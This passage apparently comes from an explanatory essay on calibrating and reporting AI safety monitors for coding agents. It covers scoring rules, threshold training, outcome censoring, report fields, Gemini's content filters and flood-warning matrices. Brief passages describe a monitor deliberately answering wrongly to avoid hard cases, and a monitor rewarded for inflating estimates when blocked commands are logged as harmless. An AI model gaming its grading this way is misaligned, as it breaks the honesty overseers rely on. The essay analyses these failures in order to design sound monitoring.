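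A monitor that must name the damage a command would do could avoid hard cases in the same way, by deliberately giving a wrong answer. A monitor that reports only a probability of harm can't do this, so its developer can use the Brier score alone. If the developer has labels for the training cases, reinforcement learning may be unnecessary. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that training directly on the scoring rule reaches the same optimum without the randomness of trial and error.

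*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that even a strictly proper reward only gives a model an incentive to report honest confidence, and a trained model may fall short of the optimum. Tan and colleagues compared rewards under which honest confidence is always best, but which penalise small overstatements and understatements differently. Models whose rewards were more lenient towards overstatement were generally more overconfident than those whose rewards were more lenient towards understatement. Leniency towards understatement did not always make models underconfident, though, and one such model was well calibrated on a set of mathematics problems. A developer may therefore raise or lower a monitor's estimates just by choosing between scoring rules that both, in theory, reward honesty.

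### Putting the threshold in the prompt

A developer can also train a model to follow a threshold without stating any probability. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose telling a model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t. The scoring works as in Wang and colleagues' exam experiment, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. They call following this rule at every t *behavioural calibration*.

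Without training, models don't reliably adjust how often they abstain to the penalty for mistakes. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. The models abstained more often when the penalty was larger, but not often enough. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

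An earlier attempt to train one model for many thresholds had failed, and He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to the training algorithm. The algorithm compares several attempts at the same question and divides the differences in reward by their spread. If every attempt is either right or wrong, with no abstentions, this division cancels the size of the penalty, and the model is trained the same way whether a mistake loses 1 point or 9. He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the largest penalties. Raising the requested accuracy from 10% to 90% then raised a small model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49% and the accuracy of its answers from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested.

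This method and Damani and colleagues' reward have the same aim. He and colleagues use a score that gives an answer c − t points if the model answers at threshold t, and nothing if it abstains. A model with confidence q should answer at every threshold up to q. Twice its total over all thresholds is

2 × ∫ (c − t) dt, from t = 0 to t = q,
= 2cq − q²
= c − (q − c)²,

which is Damani and colleagues' reward. The last step works because c is always 0 or 1.

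Each method has a practical weakness for monitoring. He and colleagues trained one model with Damani and colleagues' reward, but its confidence estimates came only in tenths, which is useless to an operator with a threshold of 0.048. The model trained on thresholds responded to steps of 0.01, but it outputs a decision, not an estimate. To recover an estimate, the operator would have to run the model on the same session at many thresholds and find where the decision changes, and it might change more than once.

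### Preference training can distort good estimates

Developers also train models on comparisons, in which a judge picks the better of two outputs. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* that truthful comparisons can make accurate probabilities worse. Their model predicted what would happen when a simulated robot arm pushed a cube past a fragile object. At first, its hazard probabilities were off by only 2.4 percentage points on average. They then trained the model further, using a judge that picked whichever of two possible outcomes was closer to what had happened.

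The *Bradley–Terry* method assumes that an outcome with probability p wins p/(p + q) of its comparisons against an outcome with probability q. But an outcome can win by being close to the truth without ever happening. Suppose a cube stops on the left half the time and on the right half the time, never in the middle. When the judge compares "middle" with "left", "middle" wins whenever the cube went right, because it is closer than "left". That happens half the time. The other pairs also split evenly, so the method gives all three outcomes a probability of one third, even though the cube never stops in the middle.

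In the robot experiment, this training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred under the given conditions, many of them hazards. In one case, the estimated chance of a hazard rose to 36.7% when the true figure was 20.0%. With the alarm threshold left at 0.23, the share of cases in which the model wrongly rejected a push rose from 1.7% to about 13%. Raising the threshold to between 0.42 and 0.46 recovered the lost performance, but choosing the new threshold required knowing the true outcomes, which the comparisons were supposed to replace.

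The result looks like a wet bias, although the training included nothing about how harmful a miss would be. A method that accounted for the judge's rule avoided the distortion when trained on the same comparisons. The inflated hazard estimates also depended on the list of possible outcomes. When Shi and colleagues removed four physically impossible outcomes, all of them hazards, the model still distributed probability incorrectly among the outcomes, but its hazard estimates were barely worse than the other method's. They tested one small model on one task, with a judge that compared outcomes. Ordinary preference training compares replies, so it may not affect a monitor's probabilities in the same way.

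### The case for training at one threshold

An operator who will only use one threshold might reasonably object to grading a monitor on all of them. *Decision-focused learning* trains a model to minimise the losses from decisions based on its estimates, even if some of those estimates get worse. This can be the better choice when the model is too simple to get all its estimates right.

Suppose that of 1,000 sessions, 800 are ordinary, each with a 1% chance of harm, 150 are doubtful, each with a 10% chance, and 50 are blatant, each with an 80% chance. A simple probe can give only two different reports, so it has to group the doubtful sessions with either the ordinary or the blatant ones. In the table, each report is the true share of harmful sessions in its group, and the operator uses the correct threshold for each cost ratio.

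| Doubtful sessions grouped with | Reports | Cost if a miss is 20 times as bad | Cost if a miss is 5 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions | 0.024 and 0.80 | 470 | 125 |
| Blatant sessions | 0.010 and 0.275 | 305 | 185 |

Training on the Brier score would group the doubtful sessions with the ordinary ones, because 10% is much closer to 1% than to 80%. The logarithmic penalty would do the same. The Brier-trained probe's probabilities are honest, but they blur the distinction needed by an operator who considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm and so wants to catch the doubtful sessions. Training at that operator's threshold reduces the weighted total of errors by about a third.

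The specialised probe does worse if the operator's costs change, as the last column shows. It also gives a blatant session a probability of 0.275, which would mislead anyone deciding which session to read first. A compromise is to average the loss over the thresholds operators might use, as *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends for choosing between models. In this example, averaging over any range between 0.02 and 0.1 would favour the grouping that catches the doubtful sessions.

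*Omniprediction* is a more ambitious answer. It aims for a single predictor that serves many cost ratios, with each operator applying their own threshold to the same estimates. At each of these ratios, its decisions should be about as good as those of the best model trained specifically for that ratio from a chosen family of simple models. One way to build such a predictor is to check its calibration within many overlapping groups of cases as well as overall. In this example, checking the sessions to which the Brier-trained probe assigns 0.024 would reveal a subgroup in which 10% are harmful. The developer would give that subgroup its own estimate. The predictor would then have three distinct estimates, and its costs in the two columns would be 305 and 125, the lowest in each.

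This doesn't refute the argument for decision-focused learning, because the improved predictor is no longer limited to two reports. Specialising may still be right for a monitor that has to be tiny because it runs on every word of every conversation, but the reason for it is much weaker if the developer can run a slightly larger one. But checking many groups requires labelled harmful cases in each, and most developers have few.

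### When acting hides the outcome

All these methods learn from outcomes, but responding to an alarm can prevent those outcomes from being observed. If the operator blocks a command, nobody finds out whether it would have done damage. This can produce a wet bias even when nobody exaggerates the risk. Suppose deleting branches and renaming them each do damage 3% of the time, but the first few records happen to give estimates of 6% for deleting and 1% for renaming. With a threshold of 4.8%, the operator blocks the deletions and allows the renamings. The estimate for renaming gradually rises to 3% as new outcomes come in, but the estimate for deleting stays at 6% because no more deletions take place. The average of the two estimates ends up at 4.5%, above the true rate of 3%.

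The operator can learn some of the missing outcomes by letting a small random share of the blocked commands run, if any damage would be minor and reversible. The operator can run riskier commands on a disposable copy of the project. A reviewer can also judge what a command would have done, but may be wrong.

Where an alarm only sends a session to a reviewer, the developer has no labels for sessions below the threshold, because nobody reads them. The earlier monitor scores 10,000 sessions a day, 40 of them harmful. Reviewers who read the 500 sessions scoring at least 0.5 find 33 harmful ones and miss the other seven. The developer can fill this gap with a *random audit*, in which reviewers also read a random 1% of the 9,500 unflagged sessions and count each harmful one they find as 100. The developer has to give audited sessions the same weight in training, because harmful sessions make up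 about 5.6% of those the reviewers read but only 0.4% of all sessions.

Audits find rare harm slowly. Reading 95 extra sessions a day would turn up one harmful session about every two weeks. After 100 days, reviewers would have found about seven, and the true number of missed harmful sessions could still plausibly be anywhere from three to fourteen a day. They could narrow that range faster by sampling more heavily from sessions scored just below the alarm threshold, as long as they record each session's chance of selection and weight the sessions accordingly.

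Training can also go wrong when the monitor's report changes the outcome used to grade it. Suppose the developer records every blocked command as harmless because no damage followed. A monitor that correctly gives a command a 60% chance of damage then gets a Brier score of 0.36, as if it had raised a false alarm. It could do far better by reporting 0.048, the lowest estimate that blocks the command, which scores only 0.0023. Allowing a command with a probability p of damage has an expected score of at least p(1 − p), which is worse than 0.0023 once p is above about 0.23%. Training on these records would therefore favour a monitor that blocks every command with more than about a 1-in-440 chance of damage by reporting 0.048 each time.

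A report can also lead investigators to the evidence that confirms it. If they search only the accounts that a monitor flags, they will find more wrongdoing there than in equally suspicious accounts that nobody searched.

The Brier score rewards honesty only when the report can't affect the outcome. The developer should therefore define the event as damage that would occur if nobody stepped in, and grade the monitor on cases where its report had no influence. The system can randomly choose a few low-risk commands in advance and let them run regardless of what the monitor reports. For dangerous commands, the developer can grade the monitor on what happens in the disposable copy.

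## Reporting the estimate, the threshold and the decision separately

If a monitor's report on a session contains just the word "blocked", the operator can't see the estimate and so can't tell whether the command looked dangerous or the threshold was very low. A better report has separate fields for the probability of harm, its severity, the evidence, the threshold applied, who set that threshold, and what happened to the command.

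### A report on one session

In the session where a coding agent was about to delete branches from a shared server, suppose that rebuilding a branch someone needed would take 10 hours and a needless block would waste half an hour. A miss is then 20 times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.048. The table shows the original report and two versions in which a miss is only 5 times as bad.

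| Field | Original report | Needless blocks cost more | Backups make rebuilding easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Someone needs a deleted branch within 30 days | Same | Same |
| Likelihood | 0.06, from 100 similar commands | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Severity | 10 hours of rebuilding | 10 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Evidence | A vague request to "clean up old branches"; a command that deletes shared copies | Same | Same |
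| Cost of a needless block | 0.5 hours | 2 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Threshold | 0.048 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Owner of the threshold | Head of engineering | Same | Same |
| Action | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |

A needless block might do more harm if the programmer has gone home, because the agent would sit idle all evening. In that case, only the harm from a needless block, the threshold and the action change. Backups also change the severity. The likelihood stays at 0.06 in both cases. If it had fallen to 0.03 after somebody edited the harm estimates, a reader would have good reason to suspect belief distortion.

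New evidence, by contrast, should change the likelihood but not the threshold. If the programmer explains that they meant only the copies on their own machine, the likelihood should rise sharply.

The event field lets someone check the 0.06 against outcomes later. The action field records the action taken, which may differ from the one the threshold implies. If a reviewer lets a command run although its estimate is above the threshold, the report should name the reviewer and give the reason. A report with a missing field can be hard to use. For example, Meta's label for disputed ages flags conflicting evidence but gives no likelihood.

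### Gemini's two scores

Google's content filters for its Gemini models already separate some of these fields. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, a guide for its cloud customers, the filters give each reply a probability score and a severity score in each of four categories of harm. They sort each score into one of four levels, from negligible to high, and the customer chooses the level at which to block. In the guide's sample output, one reply has a probability of 0.95 (high) and a severity of 0.43 (medium) for dangerous content, and a separate field marks it as blocked.

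The probability is the chance that the reply belongs in a category such as dangerous content, not the chance that anyone gets hurt. The levels also leave out a lot of information. In the same output, a probability score of 0.23 for sexually explicit content is labelled "negligible". If that score were a calibrated probability, an operator with a threshold of 0.048 would want to know about it.

The filter combines the scores crudely. When a customer uses both, it blocks a reply if either reaches the chosen level. Taken literally, this rule would block a reply because of a grave harm it almost certainly doesn't contain. An operator who wanted to minimise expected loss would weigh the scores together. Customers can do this themselves with a setting that returns the scores without blocking anything, but Google restricts access to it.

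Google's documentation is inconsistent about whether severity counts by default. The cloud guide says the default method uses both probability and severity, while Google's *SafetySetting*, a reference page in a set that Google no longer updates, says it uses probability alone. Google's *Safety settings*, which covers a different developer interface, says the filters there block on probability and not severity. For example, "The robot punched me" may be more likely to count as unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although the second describes a worse injury.

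When that interface blocks a request, the developer gets an error code such as "safety" and a short message. Google's example of the error contains no scores, so the developer learns the decision but not the estimate behind it. In both interfaces, the adjustable filters are off by default for recent models, and Cloud customers who leave them off get no scores.

### Weather warnings

The Met Office colours its severe weather warnings yellow, amber or red based on the likelihood and severity of the impact. According to the Met Office's *How are weather warnings categorised?*, the agency used fixed thresholds until 2011. Flood forecasters use a similar system. The April 2026 guide to the Flood Forecasting Centre's *Flood Guidance Statement*, a daily forecast for emergency planners in England and Wales, sets out the full matrix of likelihood and impact.

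| Likelihood | Minimal impact | Minor impact | Significant impact | Severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Green | Yellow | Amber | Red |
| Medium | Green | Yellow | Amber | Amber |
| Low | Green | Green | Yellow | Amber |
| Very low | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |

The colour works like an alarm whose threshold falls as the impact gets worse. Amber requires a medium likelihood of significant flooding, but only a low likelihood of severe flooding. Forecasters therefore don't need to exaggerate a small chance of a severe flood to issue a warning.

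The colour alone is ambiguous. Yellow can mean that minor flooding is probable, or that severe flooding is possible but not expected. The Flood Forecasting Centre notes that the two cases might call for different responses, and tells users to look at the likelihood and impact instead of relying on the colour. The Met Office's *Weather warnings guide* tells readers to check which box of the matrix is ticked.

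Flood forecasts also describe a "reasonable worst case", and the Flood Forecasting Centre states openly that floods are therefore often less severe than forecast. A council that mistook the worst case for the most likely one and then prepared for floods at a low threshold would be counting the same caution twice.

In October 2026, the Met Office and the flood agencies adopted a common matrix. Lattimore, Millard and colleagues (2026) explain in *Common Warnings Framework for flood risk in England and Wales* that the agencies had been using and describing similar matrices in different ways. They are also testing whether *ensembles*, many runs of a forecasting model with slightly different inputs, can make the likelihood ratings more objective.

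According to Netweather's *Warning matrix update ensures UK alerts display accurately on smartphones and apps*, each likelihood label now comes with a percentage, and impacts run from "minor" to "extreme". Phones classify a warning by its severity word, not its colour, and the new words fix a mismatch between the old British labels and the international ones. An AI monitor whose reports go to another company's software could have the same problem if the two companies use "severe" differently.

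### Probabilities and recommendations

The main objection to reporting all these fields is that people may handle a plain recommendation better than a probability. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested this with 240 students. In each of 100 rounds, students could pay a fixed cost, 25 tokens for half of them and 75 for the rest, or risk losing 100 tokens. The chance of loss changed every round and averaged 50%. Students with the lower cost did best to pay whenever the chance was above 25%, and those with the higher cost whenever it was above 75%.

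Some students saw the probability for each round, some saw only a recommendation to take the risk or pay the cost, some saw both, and some saw neither. Students who saw neither did best by always paying if the cost was 25 tokens and never paying if it was 75. Bolton and Katok call this choice the *status quo* action and its opposite the *siren* action. For students with the higher cost, the siren action was to pay, much as an operator might stop an agent's work because of an alarm. The table shows how often students made the best choice.

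| Guidance | High cost, status quo best | High cost, siren best | Low cost, status quo best | Low cost, siren best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 77% | 22% | 70% | 28% |
| Probability | 81% | 88% | 78% | 94% |
| Recommendation | 86% | 62% | 87% | 68% |
| Both | 83% | 82% | 83% | 91% |

Students did somewhat better with recommendations when the usual choice was right, but much better with probabilities when it was wrong. If the chance of a loss was spread evenly between 0 and 1, which fits the paper's figures, students made the best choice in 82% to 83% of rounds with a probability, 80% to 83% with a recommendation and 83% to 85% with both.

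Part of the difference came from a loss of trust. Students followed siren guidance less often after earlier forecasts had turned out wrong. Bolton and Katok's estimates imply that each wrong forecast cut the odds of following the guidance by about 5% for students who saw a probability and 9% for those who saw only a recommendation. These figures are approximate because wrong forecasts accumulate as students gain experience, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

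A possible remedy is to explain how the recommendation follows from the costs and the probability. In a second study, with 118 students, this explanation had no clear effect on how often they chose the best option. Showing them the probability again made them more likely to follow siren guidance but slightly less likely to follow status quo guidance.

Every recommendation in the experiment used the student's own costs, an advantage that recommendations often lack in practice. One recommendation may not suit users with different costs, such as Jeffrey's doctor and vet. Bolton and Katok acknowledge this problem but didn't test it.

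The evidence for simplifying is stronger in a study of professionals. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 149 American loan specialists, with 12 years' experience on average, to approve or deny applications from a real lender's records. Each specialist made ten decisions under each of five conditions, in random order. In one condition they had no AI help, and in another they saw an AI model's estimate of the probability that the applicant would repay on time. In the other three, they saw only whether the AI's score was above or below a cut-off of 30, 50 or 70. Every correct decision earned the specialist 10 cents, so wrongly approving a loan was as bad as wrongly denying one, and the right threshold for approval was 50%.

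| Information from the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Full probability | 70% |
| Above or below 30 | 69% |
| Above or below 50 | 74% |
| Above or below 70 | 67% |

The specialists did best with the 50 cut-off, although it gave them less information than the full probability, and they also decided about 7% faster with it. With cut-offs of 30 or 70, they did no better than with the full probability. A company that wants to send its reviewers a simple message therefore has to know the cost ratio first, to choose the right cut-off, and has to change the message when the costs change.

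The specialists also had no useful information that the AI lacked. Always following the AI would have been right 82% of the time, so their own judgment made the results worse. A reviewer who can phone the programmer may learn something that wasn't available to the monitor, and would need the monitor's probability to combine with that new information. Dreyfuss and Hoong didn't test showing the probability and the simple message together, the combination that did well with Bolton and Katok's students.

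Both studies are about what to display. A reviewer's screen could show "Block: 6% chance of damage, threshold 4.8%", or only "Block", while the log keeps every field. Dreyfuss and Hoong predict that tailoring the cut-off to each specialist's past decisions would raise accuracy by another 2.5 percentage points. If an operator did this, the log should hold both the cut-off each reviewer saw and the operator's own threshold, because a cut-off chosen to offset a reviewer's habits no longer reflects only how bad each kind of error would be.

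### What "unlikely" means to a person and a model

People and language models assign different probabilities to words such as "unlikely", so these words may not be a good compromise between a number and a bare recommendation. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to translate 11 expressions into numbers from 0 to 100 and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models generally ranked the expressions in the same order as people did but gave most of them higher numbers.

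The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The Flood Forecasting Centre uses "possible" for a low likelihood, so a model that summarised the Centre's forecasts could report a low chance of flooding as an even chance.

If a monitor describes damage as "unlikely", a human reader may infer a lower probability than the model estimated. A model that reads "unlikely" in a human reviewer's notes may infer a higher probability than the reviewer meant. The gap between models and people was about 2 percentage points wider for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones such as "likely", but Petridis and colleagues treat that difference as only suggestive.

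Small changes in wording also affect the probability that readers infer. The average probabilities people assign to "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85% instead of 100%. Going by those averages, a reader told that a session is "likely to be harmless" will infer a chance of harm 15 percentage points higher than one told that it is "unlikely to be harmful".

Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked separately what number the word stood for. The most consistent model, GPT-5.5, was off by 4.5 points on average, which is almost as large as an alarm threshold of 4.8%. Four models were off by more than 25 points, so they would have done better by answering 50 every time. A monitor's report should therefore give the number, and can put a word beside it, as the new British warnings do.

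### Who answers for each number

Separate fields let a company judge people on the part of the decision they control. The monitor's developers should be accountable for its estimates, which the company can check for calibration and grade with a strictly proper scoring rule over many cases. Whoever sets the threshold should be accountable for the total harm from misses and false alarms.

Suppose 1,000 similar commands each have a 6% chance of doing damage, and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Blocking them all would cause 940 false alarms. The company allows them all and 60 do damage, which is as bad as 1,200 false alarms, or 260 more than blocking would have caused. If the monitor reported 6% and the owner of the threshold had set it at 10%, the owner is responsible for the difference. If the monitor reported 2% and the owner had correctly set the threshold at 4.8%, the monitor's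 developers are responsible. Without a record of both the estimate and the threshold, nobody could tell which of these failures occurred.

The owner also shouldn't be able to choose the cost ratio afterwards. With a ratio of 10, the loss from allowing the commands would have been only 600 units, and allowing them would have looked like the right decision. Senior managers could fix the ratio in advance, or a regulator could do so where a miss would hurt the public. In a small company, one person can both build the monitor and choose the threshold, as long as the record keeps the estimate and the threshold separate.

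The record has to be made before anyone knows the outcome, because a developer who knows that a command destroyed a week's work may sincerely remember having thought it risky, even if they didn't. The system can write each entry automatically when the monitor runs and send a copy to someone outside the team, so that nobody can quietly change it later.

### After a dramatic miss

Even a well-run system produces misses that look inexcusable. If the threshold is 4.8%, the operator allows commands with a 3% chance of doing damage. About 30 in every 1,000 of these commands do damage, and nobody notices the other 970, which run without interruption and do no harm. To a programmer who loses work, it looks as though the operator ignored a danger the monitor had detected.

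Psychologists use the term *outcome bias* for judging a decision by its result instead of by what people knew when they made it. Bolton and Katok's students did something similar when they lost trust in good guidance because individual forecasts had turned out wrong. Seeing the probability reduced this loss of trust but did not eliminate it.

A log can show what the monitor estimated and that the threshold was in force before the case arose. Investigators usually can't determine from the log whether a single estimate was right, so they have to check the monitor's calibration over many sessions.

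One miss can still be strong evidence against a monitor when its estimate was tiny. Suppose a monitor has assessed only 1,000 sessions and gave each a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe. If those estimates were right, there was only about a 1% chance of any catastrophe among them, so people are right to doubt the monitor when one happens.

Readers also can't tell from the log whether the threshold was acceptable. After a shooting, people may reasonably object that a platform should have reported users at a lower probability. If the log shows that the estimates were sound, whoever is responsible for the threshold should answer that objection. If the developers are blamed instead, they have a reason to inflate the next estimate.

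A log can make a miss look worse. If a platform had recorded "1% chance of an attack, not reported" before a shooting, journalists would write that it had foreseen the attack. Managers who expect such coverage may stop recording estimates, or push staff to report everyone. A company could reduce this pressure by publishing its threshold and the number of misses it expects in advance, so that regulators and the public can object before anyone is hurt. Bereaved families would have no reason to find this comforting, and a court might still decide the threshold was too high.
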